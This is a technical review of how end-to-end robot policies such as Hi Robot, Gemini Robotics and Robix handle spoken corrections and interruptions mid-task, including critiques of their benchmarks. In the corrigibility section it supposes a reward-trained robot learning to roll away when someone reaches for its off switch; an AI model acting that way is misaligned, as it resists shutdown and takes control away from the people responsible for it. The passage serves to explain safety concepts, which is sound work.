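# Mid-task language corrections and interruptibility in end-to-end robot policies

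## Robot policies that take instructions while they act

Some robots now run on neural networks that turn camera images and a sentence of ordinary language into motion, without a hand-written program for the task. Because the sentence is an input to the network, a person can change it while the arm is moving. In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a robot clears a table, putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. When the user says "that's not trash" while the robot is holding a bowl, it puts the bowl back down.

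In that scene, a second network rephrased the user's remark as a short text command, and the policy network changed the arm's motion in response, without a button press or retraining. With the same setup, the arm can also continue the old task after the command changes. Knowing what the policy network computes helps explain both outcomes.

### What the network computes

Roboticists call the learned function a policy. It maps what the robot senses, together with its instruction, to actions:

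p(A_t | images, instruction, joint state)

The policy gives the probability of a set of movements A_t at time t, given the current camera images, the current instruction, and the positions of the robot's joints and gripper. The output is a distribution because there is usually more than one sensible way to reach for a cup. Each action is a short list of numbers, commonly seven for a single arm. Three set where the gripper should go, three set how it should turn, and one opens or closes it.

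Most manipulation policies predict an action chunk A_t, the next H actions, which the robot executes before it turns to the next prediction. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the practice to ACT, an earlier system for low-cost two-armed robots, and credits it with reducing compounding error, in which each small mistake takes the arm further from its training data. However, a chunk reflects the instruction that was current when the network predicted it. At 30 actions a second, a chunk of 15 lasts half a second, and a new instruction has no effect during that time unless the control software discards the rest of the chunk.

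The usual way to train such a policy is imitation learning. People steer the robot through a task by remote control, many times over, while software records the images, the joint positions and the human's commands. Training then adjusts the network so as to minimise the average of L(π(o, ℓ), a), where o is what the robot sensed at some recorded moment, ℓ is the instruction for that task, π(o, ℓ) is the network's output, a is what the human did, and L measures the mismatch between the two. There is no term in this for whether the bowl ended up in the bin. There is no term for interruptions either, so nothing in the objective makes an interruption costly. (Some newer systems add reward-based training afterwards, which changes that.)

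*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that people gather these recordings by picking a set of tasks and demonstrating each one separately. Every recording therefore has a single instruction from beginning to end, and the training data has no examples in which the instruction changes partway through.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model that engineers have trained further on robot demonstrations so that it outputs actions. The vision-language model is a network trained on web images and text, which can answer questions about a photograph. Google DeepMind introduced the term with RT-2, which outputs robot actions as text tokens, the same way it outputs words. This approach is attractive because knowledge from the web carries over to robot control. For example, the model may already recognize "trash" before it is trained on any demonstrations. *A Survey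 on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any model that generates actions from visual and language input and builds on a large vision or language model. This definition includes systems like SayCan, in which a language model writes a plan and separate controllers carry it out. The difference matters for corrections because, in such a system, a remark can change the plan without ever reaching the controllers that move the arm.

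World-action models (WAMs) are a newer family. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes them as models that connect predicting future observations or states with generating actions. *EVO-WAM* (2026) formulates such a model as sampling future video and a chunk of actions together, given the visual context, the robot's state and the instruction. The video shows how the task should go, and the actions are meant to bring it about. Some WAMs, such as the early GR-1, learn by predicting both future frames and actions but need only the actions at run time. A WAM receives the instruction in the same place as a VLA does, so a user corrects both in the same way.

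### Changing the text is the whole interface

In the research papers, the instruction has a time index, as the images do. The policy takes the text as input at every prediction, not only at the start of the task.

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the red block", and after the network has produced four chunks, the user changes it to "pick up the blue block". The network predicts the fifth chunk from the latest images and joint positions and the new instruction. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs observe only the current moment, so the inputs contain no record of the old instruction. Its effect is still visible, though, because the images show the gripper already above the red block.

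Under this design, a correction lasts only as long as it stays in the text. It doesn't change the network's weights, so the robot will use the same policy the next time it handles a bowl. "Correction" therefore means much less here than it does when people talk about correcting an AI system by retraining it. The formula also guarantees only that the policy receives the instruction, not that the instruction affects its output. When Shi and colleagues ran their motion policy without the second network that rephrases remarks, it did not react to live feedback at all. The phrasing may be part of the problem, since such policies learn from short commands like "pick up the cup", while "that's not trash" is a statement about a bowl, and some part of the system has to work out what to do from it.

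### Five kinds of remark

"Correction" covers at least five different requests, and they need different things from the system.

- Change the goal. In an example from *DeRail* (2026), a user asks for an apple and then, with the arm already on its way, for an orange. The new sentence can simply replace the old one. If the gripper has already closed on the apple, the robot may first have to put it back, and *ExpressMM* (2026) describes an earlier service-robot framework that generates undo steps for this purpose.
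- Add a constraint. A user says "leave it alone" about one object on a table that the robot should otherwise go on clearing. Replacing the old sentence would be a mistake here, because the original request still stands. Some part of the system has to hold both.
- Correct the manner of a movement. One of the remarks in *Hi Robot* is "you have to get lower, otherwise you'll keep missing". The goal is the same as before and only the path should change. Task labels such as "make a sandwich" are no help with that, so Shi and colleagues also extracted small movements from their recordings and gave them labels of their own, such as "move the right arm to the left".
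- Resume the old task. Once the robot has dealt with an interjection, the user can signal that it may go back to the earlier command. A policy that gets only the current text has nothing to go back to, so the earlier command has to survive somewhere outside it.
- Stop. The user wants no further movement, whatever the task was.

Some remarks fall between two of these categories. A person who tells a sandwich-making robot "That's all, no more" presumably means no more fillings, but it is unclear whether the robot should still add the top slice of bread.

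Unlike the other four, stopping need not involve the policy. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), a keyword detector picks up words like "stop", and the surrounding software halts the arm. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) involves the model more by running two copies of a VLA side by side, one acting and one listening. When the user says stop, the listening copy produces a special halt marker, which breaks the loop in which the acting copy generates movements. When the user changes the task instead, the robot first reverses its recent movements to return to its starting pose, then begins the new task. A third option is to give the policy an instruction such as "remain still", in which case stopping depends entirely on how the policy responds to language.

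### Steerable, interruptible, corrigible

Steerability is a policy's ability to carry out a new instruction from whatever state it is in. Chen and colleagues define it using a state s that the policy reaches while doing one task. If the instruction is then switched to another task j, P_j(s) is the probability that the policy goes on to complete j. The state is steerable to j if P_j(s) ≥ α, where α is a success threshold chosen by the experimenter. They apply this definition only to policies that already do well on each task separately, so that a failure after the switch shows a lack of steerability rather than a lack of skill. In their example of a failure, a robot is on its way to close an oven when the user tells it to put the bowl in the sink, and it closes the oven anyway.

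A robot is interruptible if someone can halt or replace its running behaviour from outside at any moment. Interruptibility is a property of the whole machine, so a robot whose policy doesn't respond to language is still interruptible if a keyword detector or a power switch can stop it. *ExpressMM* describes the usual pattern as software that monitors the task, the user and the surroundings, and stops or modifies the affected action when a new command arrives.

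Corrigibility, a term from AI safety, is a disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the responsible people without resisting or evading them.

A system can be steerable without being corrigible. For example, a developer might train a table-clearing robot with a reward for each item it clears on request. The robot could learn to switch from plates to cups as soon as anyone asks, from any position, and would then get a perfect score on a steerability test. It could also learn to roll away when somebody reaches for its off switch, because it can't clear items while it is off. The steerability test would not reveal this, because every trial only asks the robot to do another task.

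Poor steerability also doesn't imply resistance to correction. A policy that keeps heading for the red block after the user has asked for the blue one is poorly steerable, but it would be odd to call this resistance without some evidence that the policy avoids being redirected. The formula also doesn't represent who is speaking. A visitor's sentence enters it in the same way as the owner's, whereas corrigibility is defined by reference to the people responsible.

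Experiments can measure how well these policies respond when the instruction changes mid-task, at least for particular robots and tasks. The results are harder to interpret as evidence about corrigibility, because quick obedience could come from a disposition to accept correction or simply from a working text input.

### Benchmarks with one instruction per episode

Many of the experiments use two simulated benchmarks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 130 manipulation tasks modelled on everyday human activities, with 50 human demonstrations for each. One of its four suites, LIBERO-Goal, has ten tasks that use the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot should do with them.

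*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) defines 34 tasks for a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a light switch and three coloured blocks. Its long test gives the robot five instructions in a row, but the next one arrives only after the simulator confirms that the current task is done.

Neither benchmark, as designed, changes an instruction while the robot is carrying it out. Standard evaluations, according to *DeRail*, fix one instruction at the start of the episode and check whether the robot completes the corresponding task. A high score shows that the policy can do a task when it has the instruction from the start. In LIBERO-Goal, it also shows that the policy uses the instruction at the outset, since all ten tasks begin with the same scene and only the instruction differs. But it shows little about whether the policy still uses the instruction ten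 or twenty steps later, when an image of the gripper closing on a bowl is already a good clue to what comes next. Mees and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem in the much simpler policy they tested in 2021. Its success depended heavily on the arm's initial position, and they suspected that it was relying on context and had not learned to separate the starting state from the task.

To find out, researchers have to alter the benchmark. *DeRail* starts the robot with a source instruction, then switches to a target instruction at a chosen step. The episode counts as a success only if the robot then completes the target task, so finishing the source task instead is a failure.

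## How Hi Robot turns a spoken correction into a new command

Hi Robot, which Shi and colleagues at Physical Intelligence released in February 2025, uses two networks. The high-level policy rephrases the user's remarks as a command in ordinary text, and the low-level policy moves the arm in response. An observer can read the command to check whether a correction was lost in the high-level policy or the low-level one.

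### From speech to motion

The user speaks into a clip-on microphone, and Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribes the remark on a local computer. The new text triggers the high-level policy immediately. If nobody speaks, the policy reruns once a second. Each run produces a command, and the low-level policy uses the latest one whenever it predicts an action chunk. In one of the paper's examples, the user says "no, not that" and the high-level policy outputs an apology and the command "open gripper".

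Shi and colleagues write the two policies as two conditional distributions:

p_hi(ℓ̂_t | I_t¹, …, I_tⁿ, ℓ_t)

p_lo(A_t | I_t¹, …, I_tⁿ, ℓ̂_t, q_t)

Here ℓ_t is what the user has asked for, ℓ̂_t is the short command, I_t¹ to I_tⁿ are the images from n cameras, q_t is the position of the joints and gripper, and A_t is the action chunk. The user's words ℓ_t appear only in the first line, so the network that moves the arm never receives them. Any information about the correction has to reach that network through a short command like "open gripper".

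Putting the two lines together gives the behaviour of the whole system:

p(A_t | images, ℓ_t, q_t) = Σ p_lo(A_t | images, ℓ̂, q_t) · p_hi(ℓ̂ | images, ℓ_t)

where the sum runs over all possible commands ℓ̂. A correction can therefore fail in two places. The high-level policy may output the same command as before, or the low-level policy may make the same movement in spite of a new command.

Both networks start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters. The low-level policy is π0, Physical Intelligence's VLA, which adds an action expert that generates continuous movements from the language model's internal representations. The action expert learns by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a plausible action chunk over several small steps. The high-level policy has no action expert and outputs only text.

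*Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own summary of the work, explains why Hi Robot uses two copies of nearly the same model. Training on web data teaches a vision-language model to answer questions about pictures in words, so "which object should the robot grasp next?" is close to the questions it can already answer. The model makes less use of that knowledge if it has to turn a complicated remark directly into joint movements.

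Sources disagree about when a correction takes effect. Liu and colleagues say Hi Robot adjusts its behaviour only after completing the current step, which could delay its response to a user who wants it to let go of a bowl. Shi and colleagues mention waiting for completion as one possible strategy, but say they chose a simpler rule, a one-second timer plus an immediate rerun when the user speaks. Their account is more reliable because it is first-hand.

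*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of two-level systems, gives a general description that makes the rule easier to compare with others. The low-level policy executes one command until a termination condition β(o_t, t) is met, where o_t is the current observation and t is the time, and control then returns to the high-level model. Results were best when each command ended once a detector registered it as complete, though the detector had access to the simulator's internal state. For a fixed timer, the paper recommends four to eight seconds, because frequent calls to the high-level model are expensive.

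β does not take the user's speech as input, so in a system built exactly this way, a remark could wait up to eight seconds before the high-level model processed it. Hi Robot in effect adds a second stopping condition, so that speech ends the current command regardless of the timer.

### Replies and returning to the old task

The high-level policy can include a reply in its output. Software removes the reply, plays it through a text-to-speech service and passes the rest to the low-level policy. The apology and "open gripper" come from the same prediction, and the user hears the apology whether or not the gripper then opens. A reply of "sure" is some evidence that the high-level policy has registered the remark, but not that the arm will change course.

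After an interjection such as "leave it alone", the user decides when the robot goes back to the old task. This seems a sensible default, since otherwise a network would have to determine when the user's objection no longer applied.

The user presumably wants the robot to leave the object alone until the table is clear. But if the software simply restores the earlier request, the text no longer includes the objection, and the robot might reach for the same object again. Shi and colleagues don't explain how the restored request would keep the objection, and they report no separate trials of returning to the earlier request.

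### Inventing the interruption afterwards

The demonstrations used to train Hi Robot contain no deliberate corrections. Annotators split the operators' recordings of whole tasks into skills with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". Most skills last one to three seconds.

To get examples of people interrupting, Shi and colleagues worked backwards from these labels. They gave a large vision-language model the camera images, the label of a skill and the labels of the skills before it, and prompted it for something a person might have said to bring that skill about. For "pick up KitKat", it could produce "Can you get me something sweet?" together with a reply for the robot. They write this step as

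p_gen(ℓ_t, u_t | images, ℓ̂_0, …, ℓ̂_(t−1), ℓ̂_t, P)

where u_t is the robot's reply and P is a prompt that describes the task. The prompt also specifies kinds of exchange. In some the user rules something out, in others the user adjusts an earlier command as the task develops or sets a constraint such as a diet. The list of earlier skills keeps the invented remarks consistent with the scene, so that a remark about a half-made sandwich fits what is already on it.

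The high-level policy then learns the reverse, to predict the skill label from the images and the invented remark. The low-level policy learns from the recordings and their labels, without the invented remarks.

This makes corrections easy to produce, since nobody has to interrupt a robot as it works. However, the training data treats whatever the operator did next as the correct response to each invented correction. If no operator ever put a half-lifted bowl back on the table, no recording shows the right response to "that's not trash" when the robot is lifting a bowl. Labels for small movements reduce this problem, because the high-level policy can combine ordinary movements into an unusual response.

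The low-level policy presumably gets few examples of a command changing halfway through a grasp, because labels change where one skill ends and the next begins. The invented remarks can't fix this. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks are trained separately and have no information about each other's abilities beyond the training examples. The high-level policy can therefore output a reasonable command that the low-level policy can't carry out.

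### Trials in three domains

Shi and colleagues tested the system on real robots in three domains. In table bussing, the robot sorts dishes and rubbish, sometimes with instructions such as "bus all the yellowish things". In sandwich making, it picks from up to six ingredients and must account for remarks like "I'm allergic to pickles". In grocery shopping, a mobile robot with two arms collects items from a shelf, and the user may add another item partway through.

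Each method had 20 trials per domain. An evaluator who did not know which method was running gave two scores. Instruction Accuracy is the share of the high-level policy's commands in a trial that fit both the user's request and the current scene. Task Progress is the share of objects that ended up in the right place or arrangement.

The comparisons keep π0 as the low-level policy and change what sits above it. One uses GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024, which chooses from a list of common skill labels. Another is a flat VLA, which is π0 on its own with the user's words as its instruction. In the last, an expert types the commands by hand, which shows how well the low-level policy does with good guidance. Physical Intelligence gives the scores, in per cent, with Instruction Accuracy first and Task Progress second:

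| Source of the commands | Table bussing | Sandwich making | Grocery shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat VLA) | 36 / 61 | 34 / 42 | 39 / 28 | 36 / 44 |
| GPT-4o | 35 / 63 | 13 / 56 | 41 / 72 | 30 / 64 |
| Hi Robot | 74 / 77 | 83 / 80 | 72 / 85 | 76 / 81 |
| Expert human | 100 / 82 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 89 |

Hi Robot's Instruction Accuracy is about two and a half times GPT-4o's. GPT-4o often lost context once the robot began handling objects. It issued commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle", as well as commands to pick up new objects while the gripper was still full. With only 20 trials per cell, small differences in the table, such as the five points of Task Progress between Hi Robot and the expert in table bussing, could easily be chance. The gaps in Instruction Accuracy are much too large to be chance.

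Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing each of two components. When they trained the two-level system without the invented remarks, its averages on the two measures fell by 46 and 39 percentage points. It ignored clarifications such as "this is not trash" and included ingredients the user had forbidden. When they instead trained a single network with the invented remarks, its averages were 34 and 19 points below Hi Robot's, and the robot often went back to clearing every item on the table.

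Shi and colleagues conclude that both the data and the two-level structure matter. I would conclude more narrowly that the high-level policy helped only once it had trained on invented remarks from people changing their minds. The plain flat VLA, which has neither component, trails Hi Robot by 40 and 37 points, and adding a high-level policy trained without those remarks brought no visible gain over it.

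### What the scores leave open

Neither score measures how often corrections succeed. Instruction Accuracy measures only whether the high-level policy outputs the right text, so "open gripper" counts as correct even if the gripper stays shut. A correction can also fail when the robot tries to carry out the command, and Instruction Accuracy doesn't measure that.

The flat VLA outputs no text, so the evaluator had to score it on what its behaviour seemed to be aiming at. It could earn credit only if the user's words affected its motion, while Hi Robot got credit for the command alone, so the 76 and the 36 in the table don't quite measure the same thing. The evaluator also seems unlikely to have been fully blind in this comparison, since the absence of commands to grade would identify the flat policy.

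Task Progress measures what happened on the table, but it is only loosely connected to the commands. In sandwich making, 13% of GPT-4o's commands were right, but 56% of the objects ended up where they should. The scores fit two explanations. Many of the placements may have been right under almost any instruction, or the low-level policy may have partly ignored its commands and done what the scene suggested, which would help when the command was wrong and hurt when it carried a correction.

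The expert's results seem to count against the second possibility. Shi and colleagues report that π0 executed the expert's commands almost flawlessly, and they infer that most failures come from reasoning rather than movement. That's a fair reading of the tasks as a whole. However, the expert entered the commands that seemed most likely to succeed, so the results show that π0 can follow a well-chosen sequence of steps, but not how it responds when a command interrupts a movement already under way.

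The scores also combine trials that had an unusual instruction from the start, such as clearing only the rubbish, with trials in which the user made remarks during the task. The paper doesn't break the scores down by type of remark or by when it came. A system could therefore still have a respectable average if it always complied with remarks made before the gripper closed on an object and never with those made afterwards.

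The remaining evidence is Shi and colleagues' description of individual runs, in which Hi Robot put the bowl down and the flat VLA carried on. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work on a real robot, but weak evidence of how often it does.

### Earlier ways of correcting a robot in words

People had been correcting learned robot policies in words for a few years before Hi Robot. In Interactive Language, a 2022 system from Google, a person guided a tabletop arm with a stream of short instructions as it pushed blocks around. According to *Robix* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), OLAF (2023) used GPT-4 to relabel the robot's actions based on what the user had said, then updated the policy from the result. The correction improved OLAF's later behaviour, whereas a correction to Hi Robot does not change its weights.

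Like Hi Robot, RT-H and YAY Robot, both from 2024, turned a task into intermediate language commands before producing motion, and a person could change those commands. RT-H limited these corrections to a fixed set of spatial moves. YAY Robot could respond in real time to remarks about the scene, but Shi and colleagues note that it worked only with a single task prompt and the kinds of correction people had written for its training data.

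Hi Robot's main addition was the invented remarks, which let it handle varied requests and corrections without anyone writing examples by hand. Shi and colleagues liken their version without those remarks to a more advanced YAY Robot. If that comparison holds, the drops of 46 and 39 points when the remarks were removed give a rough estimate of how much the new data contributed.

### Two-level systems since Hi Robot

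Robix, a high-level policy from ByteDance, is trained on interruptions that call for different responses depending on when they occur. Fang and colleagues inserted remarks such as "Hold on. I still need it" at random points in recorded tasks. If the remark comes before the grasp, the robot should stop or change the plan, and if it comes after, the robot should return the item to the table and then plan again.

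They also scored interruptions separately, on 110 test items. The larger Robix model, with 32 billion parameters, planned an acceptable next action in 92.5% of them, compared with 55.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.8% for GPT-4o. The comparison favors Robix because the test items come from the same pool of synthetic data as its training examples. For example, only Robix had been trained on the convention of putting an item back on the table. Each test item also supplies a history without mistakes, and only the planned action is scored, so the test again doesn't measure whether the arm can carry out the action.

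More surprisingly, the smaller Robix model, with seven billion parameters, handled interruptions best when it output actions without written reasoning. It scored 91.5% that way, 84.2% with reasoning and 78.6% after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on unfamiliar scenarios rose across the same versions, from 69.9% to 77.1% and then 85.4%. Reinforcement learning slightly improved both scores for the larger model. The smaller model's result comes from only 110 items and may not generalise, but it shows that a model can get better at planning without getting better at handling interruptions.

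In trials with physical objects, Robix completed about 92% of subtasks, both when a person carried out its commands with a handheld gripper and when a low-level VLA policy called GR-3 did so on a reduced set of tasks. Some of the handheld-gripper tasks included interruptions, but Fang and colleagues don't report those results separately. They did find that GR-3 could follow "put the Oreo into the shopping basket" but not "put the biscuit box into the shopping basket". A high-level model can therefore interpret a correction correctly and still phrase it in words the low-level policy doesn't respond to.

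Other studies have found weaknesses in the same place. Hu and colleagues tested three low-level policies while leaving the rest of their system unchanged. The worst was a small VLA that they had fine-tuned on demonstrations from the test simulator. They suspect that the fine-tuning made it worse at following instructions, including slightly rephrased ones. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a system whose planner outputs waypoints, or intermediate positions, instead of a sentence, and found that the part generating the actions made too little use of the plan.

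*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the second step. In its system, RoboHarness-Zero, a general-purpose vision-language model supervises a VLA whose weights are left unchanged. The VLA gets the whole task and acts by itself. At regular checkpoints, the supervisor compares the camera views with its own plan. If the robot has stalled or is going for the wrong object, the supervisor first rewords the instruction. It can take over the arm for a limited number of movements after two failed attempts at the same step, or sooner if the robot drops something, moves unsafely or grasps the wrong object.

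A VLA called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 57.5% of 200 simulated kitchen scenes on its own and in 70.5% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervising. Shen and colleagues also ran a control with no supervisor that repeated the original instruction every 160 control steps. It succeeded in 56.5%, so repeating the instruction did not raise the overall success rate. The supervisor had no task-specific training, which suggests that GPT-4o's poor results in the Hi Robot trials are weak evidence of what general-purpose models can do now.

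Based on their breakdown, Astra intervened only by changing the instruction in 22 of the scenes that the VLA failed alone, and 12 of those then succeeded. The control run also solved three of the 12, so the new wording can account for about nine. The 22 are probably the easier cases, since the supervisor could take over the arm in the harder ones.

Chance also plays a large part in runs like these. Given the same instruction, the control failed 19 of the 115 scenes that the VLA had solved alone and solved 17 of the 85 that the VLA had failed, so the outcome changed in 36 of 200 scenes without any correction. Separating the effect of corrections from this variation would require repeated trials from the same starting point.

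The supervisor's rewordings in these experiments test whether a running policy responds to a new sentence, although no person interrupts the robot and the task never changes. In one scene, a correct sentence had no effect. The task was to put a suitable tool for peeling a cucumber on the cutting board. When the robot stalled, the supervisor told the VLA, "Place the green-handled peeler on the cutting board," but the VLA delivered a knife. The VLA finished the task only after the supervisor took over and moved the gripper to the peeler.

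## Gemini Robotics and other models that take new instructions directly

Rewording an instruction only helps if the network that moves the arm responds to the new words. Google DeepMind tried to build a motion network that handles language better by training a version of its Gemini model further to output robot actions. It announced this model, Gemini Robotics, in March 2025. The model takes in the user's sentence along with the camera images, without a second network rephrasing the sentence first.

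### A backbone in the cloud and a decoder on the robot

Models of Gemini's size are slow and need hardware that a robot usually can't carry. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, describes a model split into two parts to get around this. The larger part, the backbone, runs in the cloud and takes in the images and the instruction. It is a smaller, faster copy of Gemini Robotics-ER, a vision-language model that the team had trained to reason about objects and space. The action decoder runs on the robot's own computer. It produces the action chunks and compensates for the backbone's delay, so that a full cycle from image to action chunk takes about a quarter of a second.

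Hi Robot also has two parts, but they communicate in sentences that a person can read. The Gemini Robotics team describes no written command between its model's backbone and decoder, so if the arm goes to the wrong object, an observer has no command such as "open gripper" to check.

The team trained the model on thousands of hours of recordings, collected over 12 months, of people controlling two-armed ALOHA 2 robots to perform thousands of tasks. The training data also included web documents and questions about images.

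### What Google claims and what it measured

Parada (2025) makes the broadest claim about changed instructions in the launch post, *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, writing that the model "continuously monitors its surroundings, detects changes to its environment or instructions", and adjusts its actions. She adds that the robot quickly replans and carries on if an object slips or someone moves it. The post includes demonstrations of the robots at work, but gives no figures for how many attempts these took or how often the robots adjust to a new instruction.

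The way engineers deploy the model also affects how continuous the monitoring is. In *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots running Gemini Robotics On-Device, the robot executes a whole 1.6-second chunk of actions before the policy predicts another.

The technical report measures instruction following in five scenes, with five instructions for each, such as "Place the blue clip to the right of the yellow sticky notes". The instructions are deliberately exact, so that a robot can't succeed just by doing something sensible with the objects on the table. Each trial counted as a success or a failure.

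For comparison, the team trained its own version of π0 (the VLA inside Hi Robot) and a diffusion policy on the same robot data. The diffusion policy generates movements by gradually removing noise and has only a small text encoder for the instruction. Gemini Robotics and π0 both had higher success rates than the diffusion policy, even in simple scenes with familiar objects. Gemini Robotics outperformed π0 most clearly with unfamiliar objects and detailed instructions. π0 approached the right object if it had seen that object in training, but had trouble with descriptions such as "top black container".

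None of these trials changed the instruction midway. The team defines an evaluation task as one instruction and one starting arrangement, and runs several trials of each. Its larger benchmark of 85 tasks uses the same definition. About 28% of those tasks vary the instruction by adding typing errors, translating it into Spanish or rephrasing it, and Gemini Robotics again did better on them than the other two policies. This is somewhat relevant to corrections, because people are likely to word them carelessly, but the robot had the altered instruction from the start of each trial.

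The report's closest example of a mid-task change is a card game. A robot running a specialised copy of the model draws three cards from a dealing machine, passes them to its other hand, waits for the human to play and then plays a card itself. But the training demonstrations, of which there were at least 2,000, include this wait, and the person's move is an expected part of the game. The result suggests that imitation learning can teach a robot to respond to people if the recordings show it doing so, which recordings of ordinary tasks mostly don't.

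The word "steerability" causes some of the confusion. In the technical report, it means how precisely the robot carries out an instruction given at the start. Parada uses it to mean adjusting to changes as they happen. Chen and colleagues' definition is stricter still and covers a switch from any state. Google measured steerability only in the report's sense, and a policy could score very well on that measure while ignoring every instruction that arrives after it starts moving.

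### Written reasoning before each movement

Google DeepMind (2025) released the next version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, that September. Its action model can write a short text before moving the robot, a step the team calls thinking. For example, when told to sort clothes by colour, it may write that the gripper should move left, closer to the clothes.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that thinking considerably improved progress on tasks with several steps. It attributes the improvement to splitting a hard problem into two easier ones. The model first works out in words what to do next, drawing on what it learned from text and images, and then only has to turn a simple phrase into motion.

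Thinking also makes the robot easier to supervise, because a person reading the text might catch a misunderstanding before the arm gets very far. In one published trace, the next step changes from picking up a tennis ball to putting it in a bag, and later from picking up a water bottle with the right hand to picking it up with the left. These changes happen because the scene has changed, not because the user has asked for anything new.

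The written thought has a different role from the command in Hi Robot. The model adds the thought to its context, where the instruction already is, and then predicts the action. If z is the thought, ℓ the instruction and A the action chunk, this amounts to

p(A, z | images, ℓ) = p(z | images, ℓ) · p(A | images, ℓ, z)

The instruction ℓ appears in both factors, whereas in Hi Robot it appears only in the first. A correction can therefore reach the arm both through the thought and directly. This may make the system more robust, since a poor thought won't necessarily ruin the movement, but it also makes the thought a less reliable guide to what the arm will do. Suppose a user changes the target from an apple to an orange. The model might write "pick up the orange" while the arm still goes to the apple, perhaps because the old movement continued despite the text. It might also write "pick up the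 apple" while the arm goes to the orange, perhaps because the instruction affected the movement without passing through the thought.

### A planner that calls the motion model

Gemini Robotics 1.5 also came with a separate planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In the full system, the planner receives the user's words and breaks the task into steps. It passes each step to the action model as a sentence and determines when it is complete. In the team's example of packing a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the weather and sends the action model the instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model turns this into a segment lasting a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may break that down into phrases like "close the gripper".

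With the planner, Gemini Robotics no longer takes new instructions directly. Its basic arrangement is the same as Hi Robot's, but with up to two more layers of text inside the action model.

Google has kept this arrangement since. It upgraded the planner to version 1.6 in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026) and released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new action model that can control an entire humanoid, including its legs, and a planner, ER 2, that talks to people and manages tasks lasting several minutes.

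Google DeepMind says on its *Gemini Robotics 2* product page that users "can redirect it without using technical language". Before this release, the company said on its product page that users could redirect the robot "at any point". The change may only be editing, and neither page gives a success rate, but the company's instructions for developers give some reason to doubt the "at any point" claim.

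Those instructions are in Google's *Robotics with streaming*, which explains how to connect ER 2 to a robot. The developer describes each robot action as a function, such as "navigate", which takes the name of a place. The planner calls that function to send the robot there. The developer must mark every physical action as "blocking", so that the planner waits for the robot to finish before choosing the next step.

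If the user asks the robot to go to the hall while it is on its way to the kitchen, the planner can receive the new sentence, but by this rule it chooses the next destination only when the robot reaches the kitchen. The documentation describes no way to cancel the journey. It mentions interruption only for speech, saying that developers control how the robot's spoken replies behave when someone interrupts.

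The planner is meant to stay active during an action. Video alone doesn't make ER 2 respond, so Google suggests a "heartbeat", in which the developer's program sends the latest camera frame and a short prompt every second. The heartbeat can continue while the robot moves, so that the planner can react as soon as the outcome of an action is clear. However, the sample prompt covers only a few cases, and a user changing their mind is not among them. If no task is active, the planner should wait for the user. During a task, it should acknowledge that the step is going well, start the next step if this one is complete, or reset once the whole goal is achieved.

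Another potential problem with the sample program is that it calls the robot's function in the same thread that sends the heartbeat and the user's messages. This is harmless in the example because the placeholder function returns immediately. If a developer replaced it with an ordinary function that returned only when the robot arrived, the program would send nothing to the planner until then.

A developer could still let a robot running ER 2 change course by adding a function that cancels the current action, or by keeping every action short. But much of the robot's responsiveness would then come from the developer's program, so testing the Gemini models alone would not show how a finished robot responds.

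A planner that waits for a step to finish also needs to be able to tell when it has finished. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports two tests of this ability. In the first, ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly complete, with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. In the second, it identified the moment at which something happened, such as the point to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Both tests cover ordinary progress, and Hansen and Xu report none in which a user interrupts.

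ER 2 reportedly halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. The person's position triggers the halt, without any instruction. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature.

### π0.5 and a separate source of instructions

Physical Intelligence, which built Hi Robot, later put more of the hierarchy into one model with π0.5 in 2025 and π0.7 in 2026. π0.5 first predicts a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts the movement for it. Hi Robot follows the same two steps, but in π0.5 one model does both. An observer can still read the subtask, and there is no longer a separate planner that might output a subtask the motion policy has never learned.

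Processing language and movement in the same network doesn't ensure that instructions have the intended effect. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, found that instructions with almost the same meaning could make a VLA behave very differently. To address this, they trained a separate language model to write instructions for π0.5, whose weights they left unchanged. The language model sends a sentence each time π0.5 is about to predict a new chunk.

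The difficulty is to know which sentences work, and Jeong and colleagues settled this by trial. They recorded 50 videos of the robot for each task and had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing, frame by frame. A second model learned to produce such descriptions as instructions. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each sequence of instructions in 16 ways, and the researchers ran the results on π0.5. They scored each sequence by its improvement,

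Δ = P(success | the new sequence) − P(success | the original instruction, repeated)

and trained the language model on the sequences with the highest Δ.

In the settings used to train it, the final system improved π0.5's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real robot. The simulated training scenes had backgrounds and camera angles that were new to π0.5, which left more room for improvement than familiar scenes would have. But π0.5's weights did not change, so it must already have had skills that it did not use when given the original instruction.

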